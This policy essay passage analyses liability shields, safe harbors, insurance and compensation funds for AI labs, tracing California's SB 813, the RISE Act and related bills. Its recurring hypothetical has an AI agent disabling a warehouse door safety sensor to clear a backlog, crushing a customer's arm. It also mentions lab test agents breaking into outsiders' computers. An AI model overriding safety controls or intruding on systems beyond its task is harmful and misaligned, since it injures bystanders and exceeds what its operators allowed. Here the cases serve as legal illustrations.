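| Audit admitted as evidence | That the audit took place | Carelessness, causation and loss | Her whole loss |
| Lower regulatory penalties | Compliance, to the regulator | Carelessness, causation and loss | Her whole loss |

If a lab has immunity or a complete defense, an injured person can win only if an exception applies, even if the lab was careless. A company is reckless if it knows of a serious risk and ignores it. It acts intentionally, roughly speaking, only if it means to cause the harm or is practically certain that the harm will follow. A lab that releases a model after seeing it fail dangerously in tests may well be reckless, but it hardly ever intends to hurt anyone. Protection with an exception only for intentional misconduct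 therefore covers almost every accident an AI system is likely to cause.

A liability cap limits how much a lab pays if it loses in court, but doesn't change how the court decides the case. California has capped compensation for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases since 1975, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry pays for a single accident. The hypothetical lab from earlier has, with audits, a 0.5% yearly chance of losing a $20 billion judgment, so a $10 billion cap would reduce its expected liability from $100 million a year to $50 million. A rule that halved its chance of losing in court would save it just as much, but victims would then win half as often and recover all their losses, rather than recovering half whenever they won. A cap is worth less to a small lab, because bankruptcy already limits what its victims can collect.

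The value of a presumption of care depends on how much evidence is needed to overcome it. The injured person already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption that disappears once she produces some evidence of it changes little. It mainly hurts people who have no such evidence. Courts sometimes let a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself, when that kind of accident seldom happens without carelessness, and a presumption of care could block that inference. Injured people might often need the inference in AI cases, because the lab holds the logs. A presumption that only "clear and convincing" evidence could overcome would be much stronger, and some labs would prefer it to a high liability cap.

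The last two forms give a lab little or no help in a private lawsuit. A lab can usually tell a jury about its audits already, and lower regulatory penalties only reduce fines. Those fines go to the government, so reducing them takes nothing from injured people, but it helps a lab only where a regulator can fine it.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California's SB 813 moved down this ranking as the legislature amended it. The bill originally dealt with how long occupational therapists keep their records, as the successive texts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. By March 2025, its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had replaced that text with a plan for certifying AI. The state's Attorney General would designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications whose developers took "heightened care" to prevent injury and property damage.

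In California, a bill's sponsor is often an outside group that promotes it. This bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organization that hoped to become a certifier. Fathom estimated that only a handful of bodies, including itself, were likely to qualify, according to *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee staff's analysis of the bill.

A hypothetical lawsuit shows what each version would change. A warehouse company rents an AI agent from a lab to run its doors and conveyor belts. When an employee tells the agent to clear a backlog, it switches off the sensor that stops a loading door from closing on people. The door crushes the arm of a customer collecting an order, and her losses come to $2 million. The lab's test records show that the model had switched off safety sensors twice before its release, and the warehouse company had ignored an earlier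 near miss. The model still held a valid certificate.

Under the March 2025 text, the certificate would have been a complete defense to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The lab would win by producing the certificate, because the test records prove only that it knew of a risk, not that it intended harm. The warehouse company would also win, because the clause protected any defendant, so the customer would get nothing from either company.

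The committee's staff gave a similar example, in which a company notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer, and the only consequence would be that the certifier might lose its designation.

The staff objected that immunity makes injured people bear losses they are not responsible for. They also expected protected companies to take less care, and certifiers competing for clients to lower their standards. However, they approved of independent evaluation, and thought the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough reward for getting certified without the state offering legal protection.

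The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the defense was unnecessary if a certifier's standards were good, because a court can already accept that a company that met them was careful. If the standards were poor, it argued, the defense was harmful, because meeting them shouldn't protect a company from liability. This is a strong argument, but it overlooks one reason a careful lab might want immunity. Juries make mistakes, and a lab has to pay its lawyers even when it wins.

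A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought AI changes too fast for traditional agencies and independent experts could keep standards up to date. That is a reason to have certifiers, but it doesn't explain why a certificate should defeat an injured person's claim.

Business groups also opposed the first version, though it offered companies near-total protection. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "significant harm" were unclear and that the certifying bodies excluded industry. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to rely on existing standards organizations. Both groups represent many companies besides the frontier labs, and most of those companies had little reason to fear an enormous AI lawsuit. Still, their reaction resembles what Coglianese and Nash found in environmental programs, where the conditions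 attached to a reward could deter companies.

In May 2025, about a month after proposing the complete defense, McNerney dropped it, and the Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10 to 0. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the new version created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care.

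In the warehouse case, the court would begin by presuming that the lab had been careful. The customer could rebut this presumption with any admissible evidence the court found contrary to it, and the lab's own test records would probably be enough. The jury would then decide as in any negligence case, and she could recover the full $2 million. If the lab had kept no records, she might have had no evidence to rebut the presumption. She could still have sued the warehouse company on the usual terms, because the new clause protected only developers.

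This presumption was weak, and it would also have had drawbacks. The California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) repeats a warning from fiscal staff that the presumption could encourage more claims and make trials more complex. It's hard to see why a rule that favors defendants would encourage people to sue them. The prediction about complexity is more believable, since judges would have had to decide in each case whether the evidence overcame the presumption.

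In January 2026, McNerney removed the presumption as well. The bill still provided for a state commission and certifiers, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs), but it offered no legal reward for using them, so it would not have affected the customer's lawsuit. TechNet, which had opposed the bill when it offered immunity, now objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives".

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) sets out the July 2026 amendments that produced the final wording on liability. By then, the plaintiffs' lawyers had dropped off the list of opponents, leaving only business groups. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard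 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

In the warehouse case, the lab could tell the jury that an outside auditor had examined its controls. The customer could reply with the test records. She would still have to prove carelessness and could still recover $2 million.

The clause makes the fact that an audit took place relevant, whatever the auditor found, so an audit that had warned the lab about the sensors would help the customer. The July draft referred to an audit "on the system or model", but the signed law omits those words and defines a covered audit as one of internal controls, processes or systems. A lab might therefore rely on an audit that never tested the model that caused the injury, although a jury would probably give such an audit little weight.

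In a legal commentary on the new law, Mondaq says the clause's exact meaning is unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Labs probably can't use the clause yet, because it depends on standards that a state agency still has to identify. The law gave the agency until January 2028 to set its criteria for IVOs, but Newsom has since ordered it to finish by 1 May 2027.

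The clause gives labs very little reason to volunteer for an audit. Courts could already consider an audit, so the clause saves a lab almost nothing in expected liability. The law doesn't require audits, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a lab liable. A lab might still want an audit because it could prevent an accident or impress customers, but both reasons existed before the law.

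### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

A federal bill offered stronger protection over a narrower area. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act; U.S. Senate, 2025) in June 2025. It would make AI developers immune from lawsuits over errors their products make when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use them to serve clients.

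To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before releasing a product, and keep both up to date. The model card describes the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including those users don't normally see. The developer could leave out trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures and the tasks it suits.

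Suppose a radiologist relies on an AI product that wrongly reports a scan as clear, and a patient's cancer goes untreated. The patient could still sue the radiologist for malpractice. To recover damages from the developer, she would have to show that it had not met the conditions for immunity or that it had acted recklessly or willfully. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new type of failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused.

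In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), the senator denied that the bill would create "blanket immunity". She was right about its scope, since the bill wouldn't cover the warehouse case, where no licensed professional was serving a client, or an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Its exception for recklessness is also wider than the one in the first version of SB 813. If the wider exception had applied in the warehouse case, the test records might have been enough for the customer to win.

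The bill has one clear advantage as a model for commitments, which is that outsiders can see whether a company has published a document. But it sets no minimum level of safety and requires no outside check of what the developer publishes. A developer that frankly described a poor product would get the same immunity as one that built a good product. The professional would have to notice the warnings, and the professional's insurance might cover less than the developer could pay.

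The RISE Act has stalled. The American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors. In June 2026, PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the bill as in the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, would reportedly have shielded developers that publish safety reports. Its exact terms and outcome are unconfirmed, so it is weak evidence of what legislators will accept. The Illinois legislature did pass SB 315. According to the California Assembly committee, that bill requires large frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue to hire outside auditors every year and publish summaries of the auditors' findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, although the committee's description includes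 no protection from lawsuits, which suggests that at least two frontier labs were willing to accept compulsory audits without getting immunity in return.

### Proposals that would increase liability

On 7 October 2026, a week after the Joint Commitment, Representative Lori Trahan released her draft CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. They would not have to find a person who intended the harm. Third parties are those who have no contract with the developer. Hugging Face, for example, had no contract covering OpenAI's test.

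Trahan's draft offers labs no protection, but a law like it could still lead them to sign a commitment. The second invented lab would gain $120 million in reputation by signing and would have to pay $300 million to comply. If the new law doubled the lab's expected liability without a commitment, from $200 million a year to $400 million, audits that halved the chance of harm would save it $200 million. With the reputational gain, signing would be worth $320 million, and the lab would sign without any legal protection. It might instead hire the auditors and refuse to sign, but the public would still benefit from the audits.

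Some Republicans have also proposed more liability. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to sue. Developers could face claims for defective design and failure to warn, as well as strict liability, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

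In March 2026, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill with similar claims. It would cover financial and reputational harm as well as injury (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230*). That would matter in hacking cases, where the loss is usually financial. Courts would also refuse to enforce contract terms that unreasonably limited a company's liability, so a lab could not escape the law through its terms of service. Neither Blackburn's draft nor the other two proposals have become law.

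### Preemption

Labs also want to avoid having to follow different rules in different states. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, while the Illinois bill adds yearly audits. TechNet warned the California Assembly committee that Ohio and Connecticut were working on their own verification schemes, and that the states' standards might be technically incompatible. Preemption would let Congress replace such laws with a single federal one.

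How much a federal law helps labs depends on whether it sets a ceiling or a floor. Under a ceiling, states cannot require more than Congress does. A floor overrides only weaker state rules, so a national lab still has to meet the strictest rule in the country.

In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft (see Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*) that would have stopped states from regulating the development of frontier models. In return, according to the California Assembly committee, large labs would have had to engage federally licensed verifiers twice a year and give them unredacted records. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that states could still have regulated models after deployment and passed laws of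 "general applicability".

That last exception is important for injured people because American tort law is mostly state law. A preemption clause that displaced tort law would work as immunity, even if it never mentioned lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court considered a federal statute that barred states from adding their own "requirements" for certain federally approved medical devices. The Court decided that a state's negligence rules counted as requirements, so a patient whose catheter had burst could not sue the manufacturer under them. To avoid this result, Congress would have to write into an AI statute that people can still sue under state tort law. The RISE Act instead expressly overrides state claims wherever its immunity applies.

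Preemption is also a poor way to persuade an individual lab to sign a voluntary commitment, because if Congress simply blocks state laws, a lab that refuses to sign benefits as much as one that signs. Congress could avoid this problem by exempting from state rules only labs that accept federal audits. Unconditional preemption can still work as a political bargain, in which the industry supports a federal safety law in exchange for uniform rules.

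That bargain became less likely in November 2026, when Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the audit bill she had written with Obernolte, to set a federal floor. The change is better for injured people and strict states, but it removes most of the benefit of preemption for labs, because they would have to obey the federal law as well as any stricter state laws. Uniform federal standards might still save labs some duplicated work, for instance if states agreed to accept the federal audit.

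### Easier compliance in the European Union

The EU offers companies a milder reward, backed by law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models also have duties concerning serious risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

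A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. One that refuses has to find another way to convince the Commission that it complies, and can expect more requests for information. When the Commission sets a fine for a signatory, it must take the commitments into account. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more, so a company with revenue of $100 billion could face a fine of $3 billion. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. The code doesn't protect anyone against private lawsuits.

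Most leading Western labs signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Amazon. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. No major Chinese lab was on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025.

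Such a small reward was enough because the Act binds companies whether or not they sign. Signing adds only the code's requirements that go beyond the Act, and the company doesn't have to prove compliance some other way. Most of the code is therefore a way of obeying the law, whereas the Joint Commitment has no law behind it. Meta and xAI both signed the Joint Commitment, although Meta had refused the European code and xAI had accepted only one of its three chapters.

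## Keeping labs careful once they are protected

### How liability affects precautions

A company that doesn't pay for harm has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is the main objection to giving labs legal protection in return for commitments. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee raised it against SB 813's immunity clause. They expected certified developers to do little more than the minimum the certifier required.

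The economist Steven Shavell did much to develop the standard model of how liability affects care, in which a company takes a precaution when it costs less than the liability it avoids. A company that pays for all the harm it causes weighs the same costs and benefits as society. It keeps adding precautions until one more would cost as much as the harm it prevents (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*).

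In this invented example, a lab's models cause expected harm of $200 million a year, and a precaution costing $60 million a year would halve that harm. The precaution is worth taking because it would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year. In the table, the lab pays for all the harm unless a statute protects it.

| Rule | Lab's yearly cost with the precaution | Lab's yearly cost without it | Takes it? |
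|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $60m + $100m = $160m | $200m | Yes |
| All payouts halved regardless | $60m + $50m = $110m | $100m | No |
| Payouts halved only with the precaution, which an auditor can see | $60m + $50m = $110m | $200m | Yes |
| Payouts halved only with the precaution, which an auditor can't see | $60m + $50m = $110m | $100m | No |

Suppose a precaution costs a lab $60 million and cuts its expected liability payouts from $200 million to $100 million. Under full liability, the lab takes the precaution because it saves more than it costs. If a statute halves all payouts regardless, the precaution saves only $50 million, so the lab skips it. If the statute halves payouts only for labs that take the precaution, and an auditor can see whether they have, the lab takes it because its total expected cost is $110 million with the precaution and $200 million without. If the auditor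 can't see this, the lab gets the protection either way and skips the precaution.

A safe harbor therefore replaces liability as the incentive for precautions that an audit can observe, but weakens the incentive for other precautions. An auditor can check whether a lab has sealed off its test environment or run a particular test, but will find it much harder to check how thoroughly the staff searched for unlisted kinds of failure or whether a manager took an engineer's worries seriously. Liability gives a lab a reason to search thoroughly and take such worries seriously without anyone having to specify how.

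Negligence law has a similar weakness, because a court can judge only the precautions it learns about. But a court knows what went wrong and can ask which precaution would have prevented it, whereas an auditor has to decide in advance what to look for.

In the example, the public gains nothing even from the safe harbor with a competent auditor, because the lab would have taken the precaution anyway under full liability. Injured people also lose $50 million a year in compensation. A safe harbor improves safety only if labs would otherwise skip the precautions it requires.

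### When liability deters poorly

Supporters of legal protection reply that labs do skip such precautions because they seldom face full liability. A lab may be unable to pay for a disaster, victims may be unable to prove what caused their losses, and the lab's lawyers may advise it not to record risks.

The same example shows how far this reply goes. Suppose the lab expects to pay only a share *f* of the harm it causes. Without protection, the precaution saves it $100 million × *f*, so it takes the precaution only if *f* is above 60%. Under a safe harbor that halves payouts, it takes the precaution if

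$60m + $50m × *f* < $200m × *f*

which is true if *f* is above 40%. If the safe harbor offers complete immunity, the threshold is 30%.

A lab that expects to pay for half of the harm would therefore take the precaution only under the safe harbor, while a lab that expects to pay for a fifth would skip it even if offered immunity. The supporters' argument works only if liability is weak but not very weak.

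A company that can't pay for the harm it causes is called judgment-proof. Suppose a lab has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $500 billion disaster and could pay $50 billion before going bankrupt. A precaution that halved the chance would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year but save the lab only $250 million, so the lab would refuse to spend $300 million on it.

There is good evidence of this effect in other industries. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas insurance requirement that made it harder for oil and gas companies to avoid environmental costs through bankruptcy. Small companies' environmental records improved. These companies also produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

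It is less clear how well this describes the leading AI labs. Trout asked whether they could pay a $20 billion judgment, which he thought was about the most commercial insurers could cover. Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, but that it might bankrupt many of the startups. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors.

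Those figures are now out of date. Trout put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion. In August 2026, Reuters cited a source who put it above $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). A lab couldn't use all its revenue to compensate victims, but a $20 billion judgment is much less likely to ruin a leading lab than it was then. The problem remains for larger disasters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) considers direct losses of hundreds of billions of dollars, for instance from an engineered disease.

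Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay damages was not the main reason labs neglect catastrophic risks. He put more weight on the race for market share and on overconfident founders, and he doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, but if he is right, legal protection would damage safety less than its opponents fear, though it would also be a weaker reward for labs than its supporters hope.

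The argument about lawyers has some support from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022), by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, found that lawyers handling a break-in often tell the technical investigators not to write a report, because an opponent might obtain it in a lawsuit. Trout and colleagues expect companies to bury findings about AI accidents for the same reason, which would keep others from learning from them.

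Legal protection could remove that reason for secrecy, but it can also discourage companies from investigating at all. California Senate Judiciary Committee staff pointed out that under the original SB 813, a company using a certified model would be better off not examining the model's dangers, because it would then be harder to prove intentional misconduct, the only exception to the company's immunity.

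### What nuclear operators received

Congress has twice given a hazardous industry extensive protection from lawsuits while arranging another way to pay victims. In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants because they couldn't get affordable insurance against a serious accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance, limited their liability and provided government money for losses above the insured amount.

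The present scheme has three tiers, as Trout and colleagues describe it. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident. The nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, so every reactor owner owes a share wherever the accident happens. The government is meant to cover the rest, but the statute only commits Congress to consider the accident and take whatever action it decides is necessary. Victims whose losses exceed the first two tiers would therefore depend on a political decision.

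If federal regulators classify an accident as extraordinary, operators also give up the defense that they were careful, so victims don't have to prove negligence. Regulators did not classify the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania that way, but insurers still paid evacuated families' living expenses soon afterward, and claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million. The two industry tiers easily covered that amount, but they could fall far short in a worse accident. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident, including cleanup, at more than 20 trillion yen, or well over $100 billion.

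Some of the evidence on safety is encouraging. American Nuclear Insurers, an insurance pool, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges higher premiums to those that do badly. Trout reports that the pool's safety ratings correlate with federal inspectors' reports and with the industry's own safety index. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while the government estimated once in 20,000 years. A later review of accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

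This evidence shows that insurers could recognize a dangerous plant, but it doesn't show that the Act made plants safer. Federal regulators license and inspect every reactor regardless of what the insurers do. Operators also have their own strong reason to avoid a meltdown, which would destroy a very expensive reactor. By contrast, an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computers may damage nothing the lab owns.

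The collective tier is the most useful part for AI policy. It gives each operator a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety, since all of them pay if the least safe one has an accident. Frontier labs already share a reputation that one disaster could ruin, but each lab can hope to avoid that damage, and a bill for a fixed share of the victims' losses would be harder to avoid.

### What vaccine manufacturers received

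In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine drove manufacturers out of the market, and Congress feared shortages. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a federal fund for people injured by routine vaccines. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, at 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents.

A person injured by a vaccine brings her claim against the government, in the Court of Federal Claims, and doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. If her injury is on an official list and appeared within the listed time after vaccination, the court presumes the vaccine caused it. Otherwise she has to prove that it did. The fund pays medical costs and lost earnings, but at most $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. Congress set those limits in 1986 and had not raised them by 2025, when inflation had reduced them to about a third of their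 original value. By then the fund had paid more than $5 billion.

Most injured people must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer. They can reject the fund's decision and go to court, but in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court held that the Act bars claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that this left nobody to make sure manufacturers kept up with scientific advances.

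Vaccines did not obviously become more dangerous under this protection. In the 1990s, manufacturers replaced the whooping-cough vaccine that had caused most of the lawsuits with one that had fewer side effects. In 1999, a manufacturer withdrew a new rotavirus vaccine about a year after its approval, because doctors' reports had linked it to a rare bowel obstruction. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve each vaccine before it can be sold, and the government collects reports of harm afterwards, so the effects of the legal protection are hard to separate from those of this supervision.

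Trout argues that a national compensation fund with a fixed levy weakens companies' incentives to be careful more than any other kind of insurance does, so it makes sense only alongside strict regulation. The vaccine program meets that condition, but an AI lab in the United States doesn't need federal approval to release a model, so Congress can't assume that a similar fund would work as well for AI. The two bargains also gave injured people another source of money, which neither the original SB 813 nor the RISE Act did.

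### Insurance instead of immunity

Congress could instead leave labs liable and require them to carry insurance. Insurance also creates moral hazard, since the insured lab doesn't pay for the harm directly, but victims still get paid and the insurer has its own money at stake. In the example, an insurer that charged exactly the expected payouts would lower its premium from $200 million to $100 million if it could see that the lab had taken the $60 million precaution. The lab would then save as much by taking the precaution as it does under full liability.

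Insurers can also encourage precautions they can't see, for example by making the lab pay the first part of any loss or by refusing to pay if the lab was grossly negligent. A certifier has less reason than an insurer to be strict, because it doesn't pay when its judgment is wrong. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares insurers in this way with the private AI auditors that California plans to recognize. It points out that American car insurers fund an institute that rates cars for safety, because they pay the claims when cars crash.

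However, insurance depends on liability, because a lab that can't be sued has little to insure against. Congress therefore can't give labs immunity and then count on insurers to keep them careful. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, a comment on a draft report to California's governor, Weil and Arnold (2025) objected to the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

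Trout and colleagues want clearer statutes on who is liable for harm from AI, but they warn against letting "blanket immunity in exchange for certification against a standard" replace liability insurance. Insurers would gain from this advice, and many of the paper's contributors work for insurance companies. But others work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813. According to the paper, not every contributor endorses every claim.

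The insurance that labs would need for a catastrophe hardly exists. Trout and colleagues report that insurers limit their AI policies to tens of millions of dollars. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the Washington think tank CSIS expects insurers to start excluding some or all uses of AI when businesses renew their policies. Insurers told Trout they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI losses for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of that amount. He expects few offers much above $500 million.

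Trout's solution is to require insurance only from the few developers at the frontier, and only for specified catastrophes, but each would need $2 billion or more of cover. They could not use an insurer that they owned alone, because the largest labs would then insure themselves. He would encourage the labs to set up a mutual, an insurer that its customers own jointly. If they refused, the government could force insurers to form a pool like the one for nuclear power.

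A mutual insurer would have engineers who understand the technology, and all its members would lose money if one of them had an accident. Trout also expects it to pay for safety research that no single lab wants to fund because rivals would benefit too. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, works in this market, but it did not fund his research.

Others doubt that insurers would make labs safer. According to a post by the Institute for Law & AI, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff think liability insurers are unlikely to set prices that encourage AI companies to reduce their risks. Another post by the institute argues that insurers probably can't model many of the most serious risks accurately. Trout accepts that comparing labs' risks would be hard, but replies that insurers can still require particular safeguards and charge more for larger operations. He adds that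 a government agency would also struggle to judge the risk.

History suggests that insurers handle a danger reasonably well if they have thought about it. They had not priced in an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards they stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices, and at Chicago's O'Hare Airport the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. AI insurers could withdraw just as suddenly after a disaster, which is one argument for a government backstop.

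The liability rule also affects how hard an insurer works on safety. Because negligence depends partly on what comparable companies do, a single insurer covering every lab could reduce its payouts by keeping the industry's standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability for catastrophes. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could greatly increase what potential victims pay to insure against injury. They would be worse off if that increase outweighed the gain in safety.

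AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for losses too large for ordinary insurance. Investors receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens, and that money goes toward paying claims. The article argues that the bonds would also push labs toward stricter safety standards. Trout and colleagues are more cautious because investors would first need someone to assess the labs, which know far more about their own risks than the market does. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

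### Exclusions, expiry and compensation

If Congress offers labs a safe harbor, it can write the terms to limit how much the protection weakens their incentive to be careful. The statute could deny protection for reckless conduct, but that term alone would reward a lab for not finding out about dangers. The statute should therefore also require labs to test for specified dangers, and withdraw protection from any lab that skips the tests.

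Excluding catastrophes from liability protection is just as important. Trout points out that customers can punish a company whose product hurts them by buying from someone else, but strangers can't. The rarer a disaster is, the less likely a lab is to lose business by neglecting the risk. Protection therefore does the least damage when it covers ordinary accidents to customers and the most when it covers disasters that hit outsiders. Price-Anderson does limit liability for catastrophes, but it combines the limit with compulsory insurance and federal licensing.

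The exclusion could apply to losses above a fixed sum, such as the $100 million that Trout uses to define a catastrophe. Courts would have to add up all the losses from a single flaw. Otherwise, a lab whose agents took $1,000 from each of a million people might keep its protection. Even without protection, a lab can't fully pay for a disaster if the losses exceed its assets. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed addressing this with punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. If a smaller accident nearly became a catastrophe, a court could charge the lab for the catastrophe it risked. A safe harbor that barred punitive damages would prevent this.

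Protection should also expire. Under the first version of SB 813, the state's approval of a certifier would have lasted three years. Each certifier would have decided how long its certificates lasted and which model updates required a new one. Trout and colleagues say that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, it would grow about 500-fold in three years. A certificate should therefore apply to one version of a model and lapse when the model's capabilities or safeguards change materially.

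The statute can also have an expiry date, so that Congress has to review the results before renewing it. This safeguard is weaker than it appears, because an industry that depends on the protection will lobby to keep it. Congress originally passed Price-Anderson for ten years and has extended it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, to the end of 2065.

Under the vaccine law, a manufacturer that followed the FDA's rules is presumed to have given adequate warnings and doesn't have to pay punitive damages, but it loses both benefits if it deliberately withheld safety information from the agency. A similar rule for AI would work only if someone could discover the concealment. Injured people usually do this by obtaining a company's records during a lawsuit, but they couldn't if a certificate ended the lawsuit at once. Congress could let claimants see the relevant test results and incident reports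 before a judge decides whether the protection applies.

Finally, a compensation fund could pay people who lose their right to full damages. In the example, the safe harbor leaves them $50 million a year short. If the lab had to pay that amount into a fund, its total cost would be $160 million, the same as under full liability. It would gain only lower legal costs and more predictable bills, so it would lose most of its financial incentive to sign. Keeping that incentive would require taxpayers to contribute or victims to accept less than a court would award.

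How the fund raises its money also affects safety. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks. One state closed its public cleanup fund, so tank owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. Leaks became over 20% less frequent. A fund for AI victims should likewise charge a lab more if audits find weaker safeguards. The charge would still give labs no reason to take precautions that auditors can't see, so labs should also pay part of each loss themselves.

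## When reputation rewards labs that keep their word

Insurers and courts can make a careless lab pay for an accident. Reputation could also reward a careful lab before anything goes wrong, but only if people outside the lab can tell that it is careful and can act on what they know. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab earns $10 billion a year in profit, that 20% of it comes from customers who would change supplier over safety, and that one in ten of those customers can tell a safer lab from a less safe one. Being the safer lab is then worth

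$10bn × 20% × 10% = $200m

a year. If two in ten could tell, it would be worth $400 million. Complying with the commitment in the earlier example cost $300 million, so a lab that expected to gain $400 million would sign without any legal protection.

### Who can reward a careful lab

Business customers can read a lab's published test results, question the lab before signing a contract and try the model on their own work. If they dislike what they find, they can often buy from a rival. But they mostly look for dangers to themselves, such as a model that leaks their data. They may lose nothing when a lab's test agents break into a stranger's computers.

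A customer may even punish a lab for sticking to its principles. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the dispute. It is a twice-yearly report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

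A lab's own staff know far more than its customers do. They can leave for a rival or warn the public, and researchers with rare skills are hard to replace. But their contracts may keep them quiet. Reviewers for the index thought that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

Investors see a company's accounts and legal warnings, and can sell their shares or vote against directors. They have a financial reason to care about safety only if a failure would cost the company money, so their pressure depends on the threat of lawsuits, lost sales or regulation. Insurers can demand records that a lab would never publish, but they still cover too little of the risk from frontier AI to have much influence.

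Lawmakers can summon executives and decide how strictly to regulate. But a statute usually applies to every lab, so if one lab's good conduct persuades lawmakers to regulate less strictly, its rivals benefit equally. Officials can single out a lab, but a good reputation may not help it much. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's new model Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, even though the index's reviewers had ranked Anthropic first.

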